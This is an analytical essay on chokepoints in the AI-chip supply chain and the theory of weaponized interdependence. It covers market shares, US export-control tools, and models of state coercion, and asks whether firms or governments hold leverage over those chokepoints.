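# Do semiconductor chokepoints empower chip firms or the states that regulate them?

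## Which firms hold the chokepoints in AI chips, and what tools do governments have over them?

AI chips, or accelerators, are processors that run many calculations at once. Companies install them by the tens of thousands in data centres to train AI models and run them for users. No single company makes these chips from start to finish. Nvidia, the American firm that leads the market, designs its processors and hires TSMC, in Taiwan, to manufacture them. TSMC uses machines from the Dutch company ASML and joins each processor to memory from SK Hynix or Samsung in South Korea or Micron in the United States. Some of these steps have three possible suppliers, while others have only one.

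Control of these chokepoints has made a handful of companies very rich. It has also given governments leverage, because each company has to obey the laws of its home country. Since 2018 the United States has tightened its export controls to keep advanced chips and the machines for making them away from China, and it has negotiated with the Netherlands and Japan to align their rules with its own.

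A chokepoint is a stage of a supply chain that has few or no substitutes and that others cannot soon build for themselves or work around. Leverage is the ability to change what another actor does by threatening to withhold something that actor needs. The difference matters because a firm can hold a chokepoint for years and charge high prices without gaining anything but money from its position.

### One processor, from software to data centre

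Engineers design chips with electronic design automation (EDA) software, which turns a description of a circuit into a layout of billions of transistors and checks that the layout will work. Two American firms, Synopsys and Cadence, and the German-owned Siemens EDA supply most of it. In 2025 the US government told EDA firms that they needed a licence to sell to China. It dropped the requirement in July, after Beijing agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets for American companies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). Washington thus won a concession by restricting sales of software that private firms owned and China needed.

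Nvidia is the leading designer of AI processors, but estimates of its market share vary. The Chinese business site Huxiu's *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026) gives the commonly quoted figure of about 90% of AI accelerators. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, puts Nvidia at just over 60% of the total computing power of AI chips as of about the end of 2025, with Google and Amazon making up much of the rest. Epoch AI counts the chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centres, and the higher figure probably leaves most of those out. The lower figure is better for judging Nvidia's leverage because customers with their own chips have an alternative.

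That alternative is growing quickly. Broadcom, which handles production of Google's processors (TPUs), shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Their combined computing power equals that of 2 million of Nvidia's H100s, the standard chip of 2023 and 2024, and is double the previous quarter's figure. Google and Amazon have also begun selling their chips to outside customers. Still, Huxiu reported in August that both companies remained heavily dependent on Nvidia and spent most of their capital budgets on its products.

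Customers that switch away from Nvidia still tend to depend on TSMC, which also makes Nvidia's chips. Google sets the overall architecture of its TPUs, while Broadcom does the physical design and orders the chips from TSMC. AMD and Amazon use TSMC too.

TSMC's factories use lithography machines to print circuits onto silicon wafers with light, one layer at a time. The older type used for advanced work, immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV), shines light through a film of water to sharpen the image. ASML has 98.7% of the immersion DUV market, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026). The newer type, extreme ultraviolet (EUV), prints finer patterns, and only ASML has ever built a commercial version. Each EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML draws on 5,100 suppliers, according to Low, Turner and Dean (2026), in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography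 progress*. Based on ASML's history, they suggested the mid-2030s as the starting point for any forecast of Chinese immersion DUV machines at commercial scale, and the late 2030s for EUV.

The DUV half of that forecast was about commercial scale, and China's output is nowhere near it. The forecast looked doubtful within weeks, when *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reported in late July 2026 that China had begun producing its own immersion machines, and ASML's shares fell more than 7% in a day. But *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) counts only about five Chinese lithography machines a year, against ASML's 130. Five machines prove that the technology works outside ASML, but they are too few to equip an industry.

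EUV is further off. James noted that China's prototype had yet to make a chip. In October a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a 15-watt EUV light source, with a claimed 90% of its content from Chinese suppliers. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) put even that component three to five years from mass production. One analyst compared China's position with ASML's in 2004 (Tom's Hardware, *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'*). China has more state money than ASML had and can copy ASML's path, so it may have EUV before the late 2030s, but it would need a great deal of luck to have it this decade.

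Fabrication is also a chokepoint. TSMC is a foundry, meaning it makes chips to other firms' designs, and it took a record 72.5% of the foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung came next with 5.9%, followed by China's SMIC with 5.4%, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). These figures cover all chips, including the cheap ones in cars and washing machines. For the advanced manufacturing generations that AI processors need, Epoch AI estimates TSMC's share of world capacity at about 90%, with a plausible range of 85% to 95%.

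A finished processor die needs fast memory beside it to be useful for AI. TSMC mounts the two on a shared base with a process called CoWoS, which virtually all high-end AI accelerators go through. Estimates collected by Epoch AI put CoWoS capacity at 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000–75,000 two years later, and analysts expected 90,000 or more by the end of 2026. This expansion relieves a shortage but leaves the chokepoint in place, because the new capacity also belongs to TSMC.

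The memory is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of ordinary memory chips in stacks, and packaging cannot begin until it arrives. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix took 50% of HBM revenue, Samsung 33% and Micron 18% (the total exceeds 100% because of rounding), according to EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%*. Samsung's share was 21% a quarter earlier. The investment bank Bernstein used Korean export statistics to estimate that Samsung overtook SK Hynix in the third quarter, with HBM sales of $8.7 billion to SK Hynix's $7.6 billion, as reported by 권 (2026) in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*.

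The three memory makers are irreplaceable as a group, but no single one is. SK Hynix still reported an operating margin of 80% for the third quarter, on revenue more than four times that of a year earlier (Hsiao, 2026, *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted business*). Most of that margin is rent, meaning profit above what it takes to keep a firm supplying, and it comes from a general shortage that benefits all three suppliers.

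The finished accelerator reaches a buyer about two months after packaging starts, and the buyer is most likely one of five American companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

### Whose law applies

Each of these firms answers first to its home government. The replacement times below are rough judgements, except those for lithography, which follow the forecast by Low and colleagues.

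| Stage | Dominant firms | Home government | Time to a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA | United States; Germany for Siemens | Years, for the most advanced designs |
| Processor design | Nvidia | United States | Partial substitutes already on sale |
| EUV machines | ASML | Netherlands | Late 2030s for China |
| Immersion DUV machines | ASML | Netherlands | A few Chinese machines now; mid-2030s at scale |
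| Fabrication and packaging | TSMC | Taiwan | Several years |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea; United States for Micron | About a year to switch among the three; years for a newcomer |
| Data centres | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | United States | A year or two, for anyone who can get the chips |

Legal authority over AI chips is more concentrated than ownership. If SK Hynix refused to supply a customer, the customer would turn to Samsung. But the South Korean government has jurisdiction over both companies, which together sell about four-fifths of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Similarly, Google's chips weaken Nvidia's hold on its customers but not the US government's, since Google is also an American company. A government can therefore hold a chokepoint where no single firm does, and competition between firms doesn't weaken the government's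 position as long as they share a jurisdiction. This is a good reason to suspect that chokepoints empower states more than firms, but it isn't conclusive, because a government with legal authority over memory still can't manufacture it.

### Why a profitable monopoly may command nobody

Nvidia's dealings with China in 2025 show that a firm can be very profitable without having much leverage. Epoch AI estimated that the B200, one of Nvidia's flagship processors, cost about $6,400 to produce. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had announced a price of $30,000 to $40,000, which implies a margin that very few manufacturers have.

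In the same year, the US and Chinese governments decided between them whether Nvidia could sell the H20 in China, a weaker chip it had designed for that market to satisfy earlier American rules. Washington first required a licence, then approved sales in August in return for 15% of the proceeds. The Congressional Research Service reports that Beijing then raised security concerns about the H20 and effectively blacklisted another of Nvidia's chips for China.

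Nvidia couldn't use its position to push back against Washington or Beijing because it had no good threat to make. It wanted to sell to China, so refusing to sell would have hurt Nvidia itself, and Washington was already withholding the chips China wanted most. To put pressure on Washington, Nvidia would have had to threaten its own home market and the authority that issues its licences. Beijing also had an alternative in Chinese chips. They were worse than Nvidia's, but analysts have come to expect them to supply 90% of the Chinese market, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*, and a government that wants a domestic industry may accept worse chips for a while to build one.

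A firm's leverage depends on whom it is dealing with and what is at issue, so a firm such as Nvidia may have plenty of leverage over its customers and very little over a state. A cloud company waiting for its next delivery of chips, for example, has strong reason to keep Nvidia happy.

### The tools of government

The most important American agency is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls. Four of the seven tools below belong to BIS. The other three, tariffs, subsidies and shareholdings, are available to almost any government.

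- An export licence is a government's permission to ship a controlled product to a given buyer or country.
- The Entity List names foreign companies and other organisations to which exporters may not send listed goods without a licence.
- The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to goods that a foreign company makes abroad with American technology, software or equipment.
- The de minimis rule extends the same controls to foreign-made goods that contain more than a set share of controlled American content, usually 25% by value.
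- A tariff is a tax on imports, which a government can also threaten to impose unless a firm moves production to its territory.
- A subsidy is public money for a firm, often with conditions on where it builds and whom it supplies.
- A shareholding makes the state a part-owner of the firm, with whatever votes or informal influence the shares carry.

The foreign direct product rule is the main reason that the home governments listed above are not the only ones with power over these firms. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses some American equipment or software, so the rule lets the US government claim authority over goods that never enter the United States. In 2020 BIS applied it to any firm in the world that used American technology to make chips for Huawei, the Chinese electronics company. In 2024 BIS extended the rule to more chipmaking equipment and chips, and the accompanying controls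 on HBM covered South Korean firms operating in China. TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix may therefore have to satisfy both their home government and the US government, whose controls reach further.

Licences are more flexible than outright bans. A CSET study from before the strictest chip controls explained that officials had traditionally judged applications for China case by case and approved most of them, while companies on the Entity List faced a presumption of denial. CSET is a research centre at Georgetown University. This discretion lets officials ask for something in return, and the boundaries between the tools then start to blur. In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell a stronger chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers for 25% of the proceeds, and called the payment a tariff, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

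These tools also have gaps. An Entity List entry covers only the companies it names, and in 2020 Huawei sold its phone brand Honor to a consortium with Chinese government backing, which took Honor outside the restrictions. The Congressional Research Service found that, as of September 2025, ChangXin Memory Technologies, a leader in China's effort to make its own HBM, was not on the list and could still buy American chipmaking equipment. An agency can enforce a rule only as far as it knows who is buying, and the sellers hold much of that information.

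The firms have the machines, the engineers and the order books, while governments can forbid a sale, tax it, pay for a factory or buy into the company. Does leverage stay with the owner of the chokepoint or pass to the owner's regulator? In the best-known answer, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argued in 2019 that it is states with authority over a network's hubs that can turn those hubs against others.

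## What does the theory of weaponized interdependence say about firms?

In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), Farrell and Newman argued that companies build networks in search of efficiency and market power, the networks develop a few central hubs, and states later use those hubs for purposes the builders never intended. They thought the most important networks had become more lopsided over time. This went against an older view of globalisation, which the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye did much to develop. It held that trade makes countries depend on one another, so a country that puts pressure on its partners also hurts itself, and that any lopsidedness should shrink as the network gains more connections.

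### How private networks come to serve states

A network consists of nodes, such as banks or companies, and the ties between them. Newcomers tend to connect to nodes that already have many ties. A bank joins the payment system that other banks use, because a system with few members is little use to it. A company at the centre of an industry also sees more of its partners' work and learns faster than companies at the edge. Over time the leader becomes a hub that is very hard to dislodge, because a challenger needs a better service and also has to get many users to switch at the same time.

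SWIFT, the service through which banks send each other payment instructions, grew in this way. In the 1970s, the bank now called Citibank developed a messaging system. Its competitors feared depending on it, so a group of European and American banks set up SWIFT as a cooperative near Brussels. About 500 firms in 22 countries used SWIFT in 1977, and by 2016 about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries did. The founders wanted cheaper and safer transfers, and no government had asked them to build a tool of coercion. *How to Fight an Economic War* (2026) similarly describes most economic chokepoints as having formed while businesses were adopting just-in-time supply chains and a financial system centred on the dollar.

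AI chips fit the pattern less well. Every bank gains when another bank joins SWIFT, but a chip designer gains from TSMC's other customers only indirectly, through TSMC's scale and experience. Shukla (2022), in *Revisiting Structural Power in the Global Economy*, describes how TSMC stayed out of chip design, put its money into factories and won so many orders that its size became an advantage. That kind of hub may last longer than most. Drezner, in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (2021), suggests that technologies with massive fixed costs are generally less vulnerable to disruption. Still, Farrell and Newman tested their theory on finance and the internet and mentioned supply chains only in passing, so applying it to chips extends it.

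The hubs cluster in rich countries, above all the United States, because Western firms led the relevant technologies when the latest wave of globalisation began. To use a hub, a government needs jurisdiction, meaning physical or legal authority over the hub, and domestic institutions that can give the hub orders, such as an agency with the power to demand records or forbid a transaction. If the hubs lie in several countries, their governments have to work together.

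A government that meets both conditions can gain two kinds of power. The panopticon effect is its ability to gather information from what passes through the hub. The name comes from Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people can watch everyone else. The chokepoint effect is the government's ability to cut others off from the hub or penalise their use of it.

Private ownership of a network helps the state that regulates its hub. Drezner points out that countries join private networks more readily than those built by a government or a state-owned company such as Russia's Gazprom. By the time a government starts giving orders to the firm at the hub, leaving is expensive.

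### Why SWIFT allowed both effects and the internet only one

Banks send each other payment instructions through SWIFT, a messaging network. Anyone who can read these messages can see who pays whom, and shutting a bank out of the network can stop much of its foreign business. In 1992 the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that fights money laundering, asked SWIFT for access to its records. SWIFT refused, compared itself to a telephone operator and told the authorities to ask the banks. It resisted for most of the 1990s and gave way only after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the US Treasury concluded that it could lawfully subpoena the data. SWIFT kept a copy of its records at a data centre in Virginia, which made refusing much harder.

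Washington needed Europe's help to use SWIFT as a chokepoint. In early 2012 an American pressure group accused SWIFT of helping Iran finance its nuclear programme, and a Senate committee adopted language that would have let the US government impose sanctions on SWIFT. In March the European Union prohibited SWIFT from serving the Iranian banks on its sanctions list, and SWIFT disconnected them. Lifting the ban became one of Iran's main demands in the nuclear negotiations that followed.

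Farrell and Newman expected the United States and its allies to be able to use both effects as long as they agreed. That agreement ended in 2018, when the United States left the nuclear deal and threatened to bring back the restrictions. The EU resisted, but SWIFT, which has its headquarters outside Brussels, dropped the main Iranian institutions, saying that it was protecting the stability of the financial system. The theory can accommodate this, since SWIFT had a great deal to lose in the United States, but it means that a firm's head office is a poor guide to which government it will obey. ASML is also a European company exposed to American pressure, because it depends on American technology.

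The internet also has hubs. About 300 cables carry 97% of the traffic between continents, and a handful of American companies hold a huge share of the world's data. After 2001, the US government used this position for surveillance. Through its PRISM programme, it compelled technology companies to hand over records on foreigners. It also demanded help from telecommunications companies such as AT&T and tapped data flows inside Google without Google's knowledge.

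But Washington did not cut other countries off from the internet. In the 1990s it had chosen to let online businesses largely regulate themselves, so it had no good way to make Google or Facebook exclude a country, though it could make banks do so. Successive administrations also believed that an open internet served American interests. In 2009 a US official asked Twitter to postpone a technical shutdown during protests in Iran. The request caused controversy, and the government never publicly repeated it. Surveillance is also more practical than exclusion, because a government can tap a cable without a company's knowledge but usually needs the company's cooperation to turn a customer away.

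With chips, the United States is in nearly the opposite position. It has the institution it needs for the chokepoint effect, since BIS exists to control exports. But it lacks anything like SWIFT's archive, because no central ledger records each processor as it changes hands.

### Firms as "passive transmitters"

Firms have a much smaller role in the theory than in the history, where SWIFT refused one request for nearly a decade and later chose between two governments. Farrell and Newman explain what a state can do by the shape of the network and the state's own institutions. They allow that a government may face "powerful domestic pushback", and they add in a footnote that companies may try to leave a network once the costs of state control exceed its benefits, but they do not say when a company's resistance will succeed.

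*Weaponized Interdependence and Networked Coercion* (2021), published two years after the original theory, was written mostly to stop other writers from stretching the term to cover every kind of economic pressure. It also concedes, in a passage quoted in Schmitz's *Hierarchies of Adaptation* (2025), that the framework gave businesses no "real independent agency" and treated them as "passive transmitters of state policy".

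If the theory assumes that firms pass on their government's orders, nobody can cite it as evidence that they do. It explains why Washington can threaten Chinese companies through Nvidia or ASML, but it assumes that Washington controls both firms.

Farrell and Newman gave firms a somewhat larger role in a 2022 *Nature* article, *Weak Links in Finance and Supply Chains are Easily Weaponized*, where they observed that only businesses know what their own supply chains look like. A government that has to ask a company what there is to weaponise depends on that company for information as well as obedience. Drezner describes weaponized interdependence as a condition in which "an actor" exploits its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. This definition allows firms an even larger role, since that actor could be a company.

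### Firms with interests of their own

In *Private infrastructure in weaponized interdependence*, Lars Gjesvik (2022) studies the companies that build and run submarine cables and argues that states cannot simply use the resources firms hold. Gjesvik accepts the theory's basic framework but finds the relationship between states and these companies more "dynamic and contested" than it assumes. Farrell and Newman had used the same cables as an example of fixed, central infrastructure. If Gjesvik is right, a state's ability to mobilise its companies can weaken even if the hubs do not move.

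Chen and Evers (2023), in *'Wars without Gun Smoke'*, argue that whether a firm resists its government's use of economic weapons depends on its country and its place in the supply chain. High-value businesses in the dominant power tend to oppose the use of these weapons because they bear the costs, while low-value businesses in the rising power tend to cooperate because they benefit.

In the chip industry, the American firms with chokepoints are high-value ones, such as Nvidia and the makers of design software. They supply Washington's best economic weapons, but they also have the most sales to lose when Washington uses those weapons. Schmitz objects that the sectors governments treat as strategic are often not the highest-value ones. The objection is fair for raw materials such as minerals, but it has little force for advanced chips, where the strategic stages are also very profitable.

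Chen and Evers explain which side a firm will take, but the firm may not get its way. SWIFT eventually handed over its records, and Nvidia had little say over sales of the H20. A firm's opposition can still delay a policy or make it more expensive for the government, which may be enough to change some decisions.

Other firms want their governments to act. Choer Moraes and Wigell (2020), whose work on "corporate geoeconomics" Schmitz summarises, identified corporate strategies that range from keeping states at a distance, which is close to what Broeders and co-authors call corporate autonomy, to actively pushing for geoeconomic measures. Such lobbying complicates any attempt to count who got their way, because a company may comply with a restriction that it lobbied for, perhaps to hurt a competitor. That compliance is no evidence that the state has power over the company.

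### Do multinationals hold the structural power?

Shukla goes further than these critics and argues that multinational companies now compete with states to set the rules of the world economy. He takes the idea of structural power from the political economist Susan Strange, who defined it as "the power to decide how things shall be done". This power comes from control over security, production, finance or knowledge. An actor that has it changes the options open to others without necessarily pressing them to choose a particular one. Strange thought an actor could do this unintentionally, simply by "being there".

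Shukla's main example, TSMC, is a good one. American and European companies once made more of their own chips, but many came to rely on TSMC's factories as it grew. Governments that wanted a secure supply of advanced chips then had to deal with a dependence that TSMC had helped create. The US CHIPS Act, which provided $52 billion for the domestic industry, was partly a response to this dependence.

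Structural power in this sense differs from leverage. TSMC can shape what Washington has to worry about without being able to make Washington do anything. TSMC spent over $2.3 million on lobbying the US government in 2021, more than Micron's $1.9 million and less than Intel's $4.1 million, and it was planning to invest about $40 billion in Arizona. Shukla reads this as a firm using its power to shape future rules. But it could also reflect Washington's power over TSMC, since companies lobby when a government can give or refuse them something, and a Taiwanese company that builds in Arizona may be giving Washington what it wants. Shukla ends by conceding that the recent populist backlash against multinationals shows that states still lead the world.

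Farrell and Newman, like Shukla, build on Strange's idea that power lies in the structure of the economy. They attribute that power to the government with authority over the hub, whereas Shukla attributes it to the company that built the hub. Neither work describes a case in which TSMC and a government wanted incompatible things and one had to back down.

### Can firms route around a state?

Schmitz attributes corporate power to a company's ability to rearrange its operations or profit from restrictions, rather than to rule-setting. He calls this ability "morphological flexibility". He argues that Farrell and Newman were too quick to assume that networks with similar shapes work alike, and he contrasts SWIFT with a physical supply chain in three respects.

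- In a payment network the message is the transaction, so a government with access to the messages sees nearly everything. Goods travel separately from their paperwork, which can hide where they came from or where they are going.
- A payment network has a few control points under a few legal systems. A supply chain runs through factories, ports and workforces in many countries, and each government controls only part of it.
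- Exclusion from a payment network is immediate and total. Companies can adjust a supply chain gradually, by finding another supplier, redesigning a product or building a plant elsewhere.

To see which companies manage this, Schmitz collected transcripts of 20,013 earnings calls, in which executives present results to investors and take questions from analysts. The calls were held by 5,605 listed firms in 80 countries from 2016 to 2025. He extracted 29,215 short passages about geopolitics and had OpenAI's GPT-4o sort them into five categories: geopolitics as a difficulty ("headwind"), geopolitics as a benefit ("tailwind"), a strategic choice such as moving production, a claim that the company was holding strong, and everything else. The model's accuracy was 84% on 1,000 passages that Schmitz had coded by hand.

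The number of calls that mentioned geopolitics rose ninefold in the second quarter of 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and stayed high. About half of the statements described headwinds, but industries differed widely. The odds that a defence company's statement would describe a tailwind were nearly eight times the overall level. High-tech manufacturers reported more benefits and more strategic choices than average, while food producers and heavy industry mostly reported difficulties. Schmitz concludes that two kinds of firm benefit from economic statecraft: firms that states cannot replace, and firms large or flexible enough to work around restrictions or pass on the costs. Chipmakers such as TSMC, Samsung and Intel belong mainly to the first kind, and they have received subsidies from several governments.

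This is good evidence about who profits but much weaker evidence about who has leverage. Executives on earnings calls want to reassure investors, and a company can benefit from conditions its government created without having had any say in them. Container shipping firms, for instance, profited from a shortage in 2022, making $208 billion, more than five times their combined profit from 2010 to 2020. The following year there were too many ships, and the industry lost $1.4 billion. The sample also leaves out unlisted companies, including Huawei, which is central to the contest over chips.

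Schmitz's industry figures on whether a company's mood lasted from one quarter to the next look unreliable. Overall, about 43% of firms that reported tailwinds reported them again the next quarter, yet he gives figures of 70% or more for defence, mining, shipping, car manufacturing and high-tech manufacturing. Those numbers are very hard to reconcile, and the labels in the industry breakdown are probably misplaced. The error does not affect the main comparison between industries.

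### When a part has only one maker

EUV lithography is the hardest test for the rerouting argument because only ASML makes the machines. If ASML is barred from selling to a Chinese chipmaker, the chipmaker cannot turn to a slower or more expensive supplier, so its exclusion is about as complete as exclusion from SWIFT. Schmitz's theory allows for this. He expects less flexibility where designs are protected, suppliers are few and new producers need years to catch up, and all three conditions apply to EUV. His contrast between supply chains and payment networks therefore holds for many products but not for EUV machines.

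Farrell used the same distinction in a 2022 interview, Japan SPOTLIGHT's *Weaponized Interdependence* (2023). If Australia refused to sell coal to China, he said, Chinese businesses would be angry and pay more but would find coal elsewhere. As in formal models of coercion, the pressure depends on the target's alternatives.

A product's sole maker cannot always control where it ends up. Nvidia alone designs its processors, yet Schmitz doubts that export controls on advanced chips work well, because sellers can ship them through third countries, smuggle them or hide who owns the buyer. Processors are small and many identical ones are in circulation, whereas ASML could hardly lose track of an EUV machine. Companies can also get around controls by redesigning a product, as Nvidia did with the H20, but that worked only until Washington changed the limits.

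Schmitz finds that firms escape restrictions most easily when they operate in many places and can replace their inputs. To relocate, ASML would have to bring its thousands of suppliers along, and TSMC would have to rebuild its most advanced factories. Even then, the foreign direct product rule could apply to their goods. The suppliers and factories that protect these companies from competitors therefore make it harder for them to escape a regulator.

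The target can replace the part if it has enough time. China held back rare earths from Japan in 2010. Its share of world production has since fallen from a near monopoly to slightly less than 60%, according to the *Nature* article, although China remains central to processing. Farrell and Newman noted that Beijing began to reconsider its reliance on foreign chips altogether when Washington cut the Chinese telecoms company ZTE off from American suppliers in 2018. In the Cato Institute's *The Economic War on China Is Self-Defeating*, Evers argues more broadly that coercion drives away businesses and potential allies and pushes China to innovate.

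If China replaced ASML's machines with its own, both ASML and the governments that regulate it would eventually lose their hold on China. Before that happened, a cut-off might win a government a concession or delay a rival by several years, while the company would lose a market at once and might later face a new competitor in every other market. ASML and Nvidia therefore have a strong commercial reason to oppose a cut-off before it is imposed, even if they would then have to obey it.

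## How can we tell whether a firm or a state holds the leverage?

A chip company that obeys an export ban may have lobbied for it, so obedience alone doesn't show who has leverage. We also need to know what the company would have done without the ban. The political scientist Robert Dahl used this comparison to define power in 1957: A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something "that B would not otherwise do".

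In *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2025) start from Dahl's definition of power. They complain that economists usually define economic power much more narrowly, as the ability to sell above cost. A powerful actor can make others pay more, but may also be able to make them hand over technology or change a policy.

### Profit, veto and direction

A chokepoint yields profit, veto power and direction, and a different actor can hold each one. Profit is the money that scarcity brings in. Veto power is the ability to stop a sale. Direction is the ability to make others do something specific, such as pay a levy, drop a customer or build a factory in a particular country.

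In high-bandwidth memory, for example, SK Hynix takes much of the profit. The South Korean government can veto exports, but it can't use that veto to decide which customers SK Hynix serves first.

Several actors can hold a veto over the same sale. The seller can decline, its home government can refuse a licence, the US government can apply its rules to foreign-made goods, and the buyer's government can forbid the purchase. A veto therefore lets an actor block a sale but not ensure that it happens. Schmitz similarly writes that states can clearly disrupt supply chains, but that it is an open question whether they can redirect them towards security goals.

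Governments and companies also tend to use the same chokepoint differently. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the AI supply chain, describes countries that have a near-monopoly on refining raw materials and exercise their power through "an export license rather than a price". A company with the same near-monopoly would probably raise its prices instead.

Profit can turn into direction over time. The economist Luigi Zingales describes a "Medici vicious cycle", in which a rich firm uses its money to influence the rules and the new rules make it richer. So different actors may hold the three today, but the same actor may come to hold them all later.

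### Four tests

When a firm and a state disagree about a sale, four questions help to show which of them has leverage:

1. Who can legally stop the sale?
2. Who loses more if it stops?
3. Who has the better outside option, meaning what an actor would have without the deal or the permission?
4. Who changed course when the two disagreed?

Counting suppliers by country as well as by firm helps answer the first question, because competitors in the same country are subject to the same government. In the master's thesis *Leveraging Interdependence for Economic Statecraft*, Kristeri (2023) does this for the whole chip supply chain with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares, which equals 1 when there is only one supplier. Kristeri finds that the United States, and to a lesser extent South Korea and Taiwan, control the strategic positions.

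Based on the three memory makers' revenue shares in the second quarter of 2026, the index is about 0.39 when each firm counts separately and about 0.72 when South Korea's two firms count as one supplier. The index works well for finding vetoes, but it is a poor measure of leverage because it leaves out the buyer's alternatives.

The case for comparing losses goes back to the economist Albert Hirschman, who showed in 1945 how Nazi Germany had arranged its trade so that its neighbours depended on it. Both sides can benefit from trade, but the side that needs it less can threaten to stop. A $5 billion loss would matter a great deal to most companies and very little to the US Treasury. But the people who bear a loss may have more influence than its size suggests. Frieden (2026) points out in *Comment on Putting Economics Back into Geoeconomics* that a good the target of an export ban badly needs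 may also be especially profitable for the exporters, who will then press their government not to impose the ban.

Losses and outside options overlap, since the loss from a cancelled sale is the gap between that sale and the next-best alternative. They still need separate questions because an actor can improve its alternatives before the next dispute. *Geoeconomic Pressure*, a study that uses language models to classify how firms respond to governments, finds that firms hit by tariffs mainly change their prices, while firms hit by export controls are disproportionately likely to invest in research and development. *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) reports that Chinese firms made such investments after the American chip controls. An export control can therefore improve its target's outside option within a few years.

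The most direct evidence of leverage is that one side changed course. Clayton and colleagues report that Western firms largely said they were complying with American demands to sell less of certain technologies to China. This suggests that the state holds the leverage, but the evidence comes from earnings calls and analysts' reports, which may not show whether a company had already persuaded the government to soften its demand.

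Counting open disputes can also miss a state's leverage where it is strongest, because a company that can guess what its government wants may comply before anyone makes a threat. Some compliance is only partial. *Digital corporate autonomy* (Broeders, Sukumar and colleagues, 2025) describes a strategy called "one company, two systems", in which a firm accepts rules it can't prevent and rearranges its business to keep selling on both sides of a geopolitical divide. The state may still not get what it wanted. Applying this test properly therefore requires a record of what each side wanted beforehand, to compare with what happened. If officials wanted a complete ban and settled for a levy, for example, they gave way too.

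### Coercion as an offer the target can refuse

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger have developed a model over several papers that explains why a target would comply with a powerful state, which they call a hegemon. The hegemon makes a demand and backs it with a threat. The target compares its inside option, what it gets if it complies, with its outside option, what it gets if it refuses and the hegemon carries out the threat. It complies only if the inside option is at least as good, a condition economists call a participation constraint.

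The state's power over the target is therefore a difference:

power = value to the target with access − value to the target without access

The state can make any kind of demand, whether for money, a change of supplier or a political favour, but the target refuses once the demands together would hurt it more than the threatened loss.

For a threat to withhold an input, Clayton and colleagues derive the size of the loss:

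loss = β × γ ÷ (σ − 1) × ln(1 ÷ (1 − Ω))

Here Ω is the share of the target's spending on the input that goes to suppliers the state controls, and γ is the input's weight in the target's production. σ, which must be above 1, measures how easily the target can replace one supplier's version with another's. β measures how much output grows when the target uses more of every input. A threat to withhold advanced chips is therefore powerful when the state controls most of the supply, the target's productivity depends heavily on those chips, and other chips are poor substitutes.

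The logarithm makes the last few percentage points of control very valuable. Raising Ω from 85% to 95% adds as much to the loss as raising it from zero to 67%. If a rival supplier grows from 1% to 10% of the market, the loss falls by half. Clayton and colleagues conclude that an alternative with only 10% of the market can let a medium-sized economy withstand much of a great power's coercion.

That conclusion fits payment systems better than chips. In the model, the target can buy as much as it likes from the remaining suppliers at the going price, but a supplier with a small market share provides an escape only if it can expand. A payment system can take on new banks fairly quickly, while China's lithography makers, which make about five machines a year, can't equip everyone whom ASML stops supplying.

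States can also combine threats in ways that firms mostly cannot. *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (2026), by the same three economists, traces a hegemon's power to its ability to coordinate threats across many economic relationships, a principle Frieden summarises as "linkage is leverage". A government can connect a chip licence to a tariff, a tax or a defence contract, while a chip company can usually withhold only chips.

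The model deals mainly with foreign targets. In it, a government can simply give orders to its own companies. That assumption is too strong for the sales that matter here, because an export licence permits a sale but does not require it. If Washington wants a share of the proceeds from a licensed sale, the company has to find the sale worth making, so the participation constraint applies at home as well.

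### When to threaten the firm and when to threaten its government

If the United States wants to keep advanced lithography machines out of China, it could press ASML to stop selling them or press the Dutch government to forbid the sales. *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (2026), also by Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, opens with this choice and then analyses a more general case.

In that case a small country has two industries. One can't produce anything without the hegemon's input. The other uses both the hegemon's input and a rival power's technology, which becomes more productive as more firms adopt it. The hegemon wants the second industry to give up the rival's technology.

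Suppose, using invented figures, that the American input earns the first industry $5 billion and the second $2 billion, and that the rival's technology earns the second industry another $6 billion. If Washington threatens to cut off the whole country, the government complies, because it would lose $7 billion by refusing and only $6 billion by complying. The threat to the first industry has allowed Washington to change the behaviour of the second.

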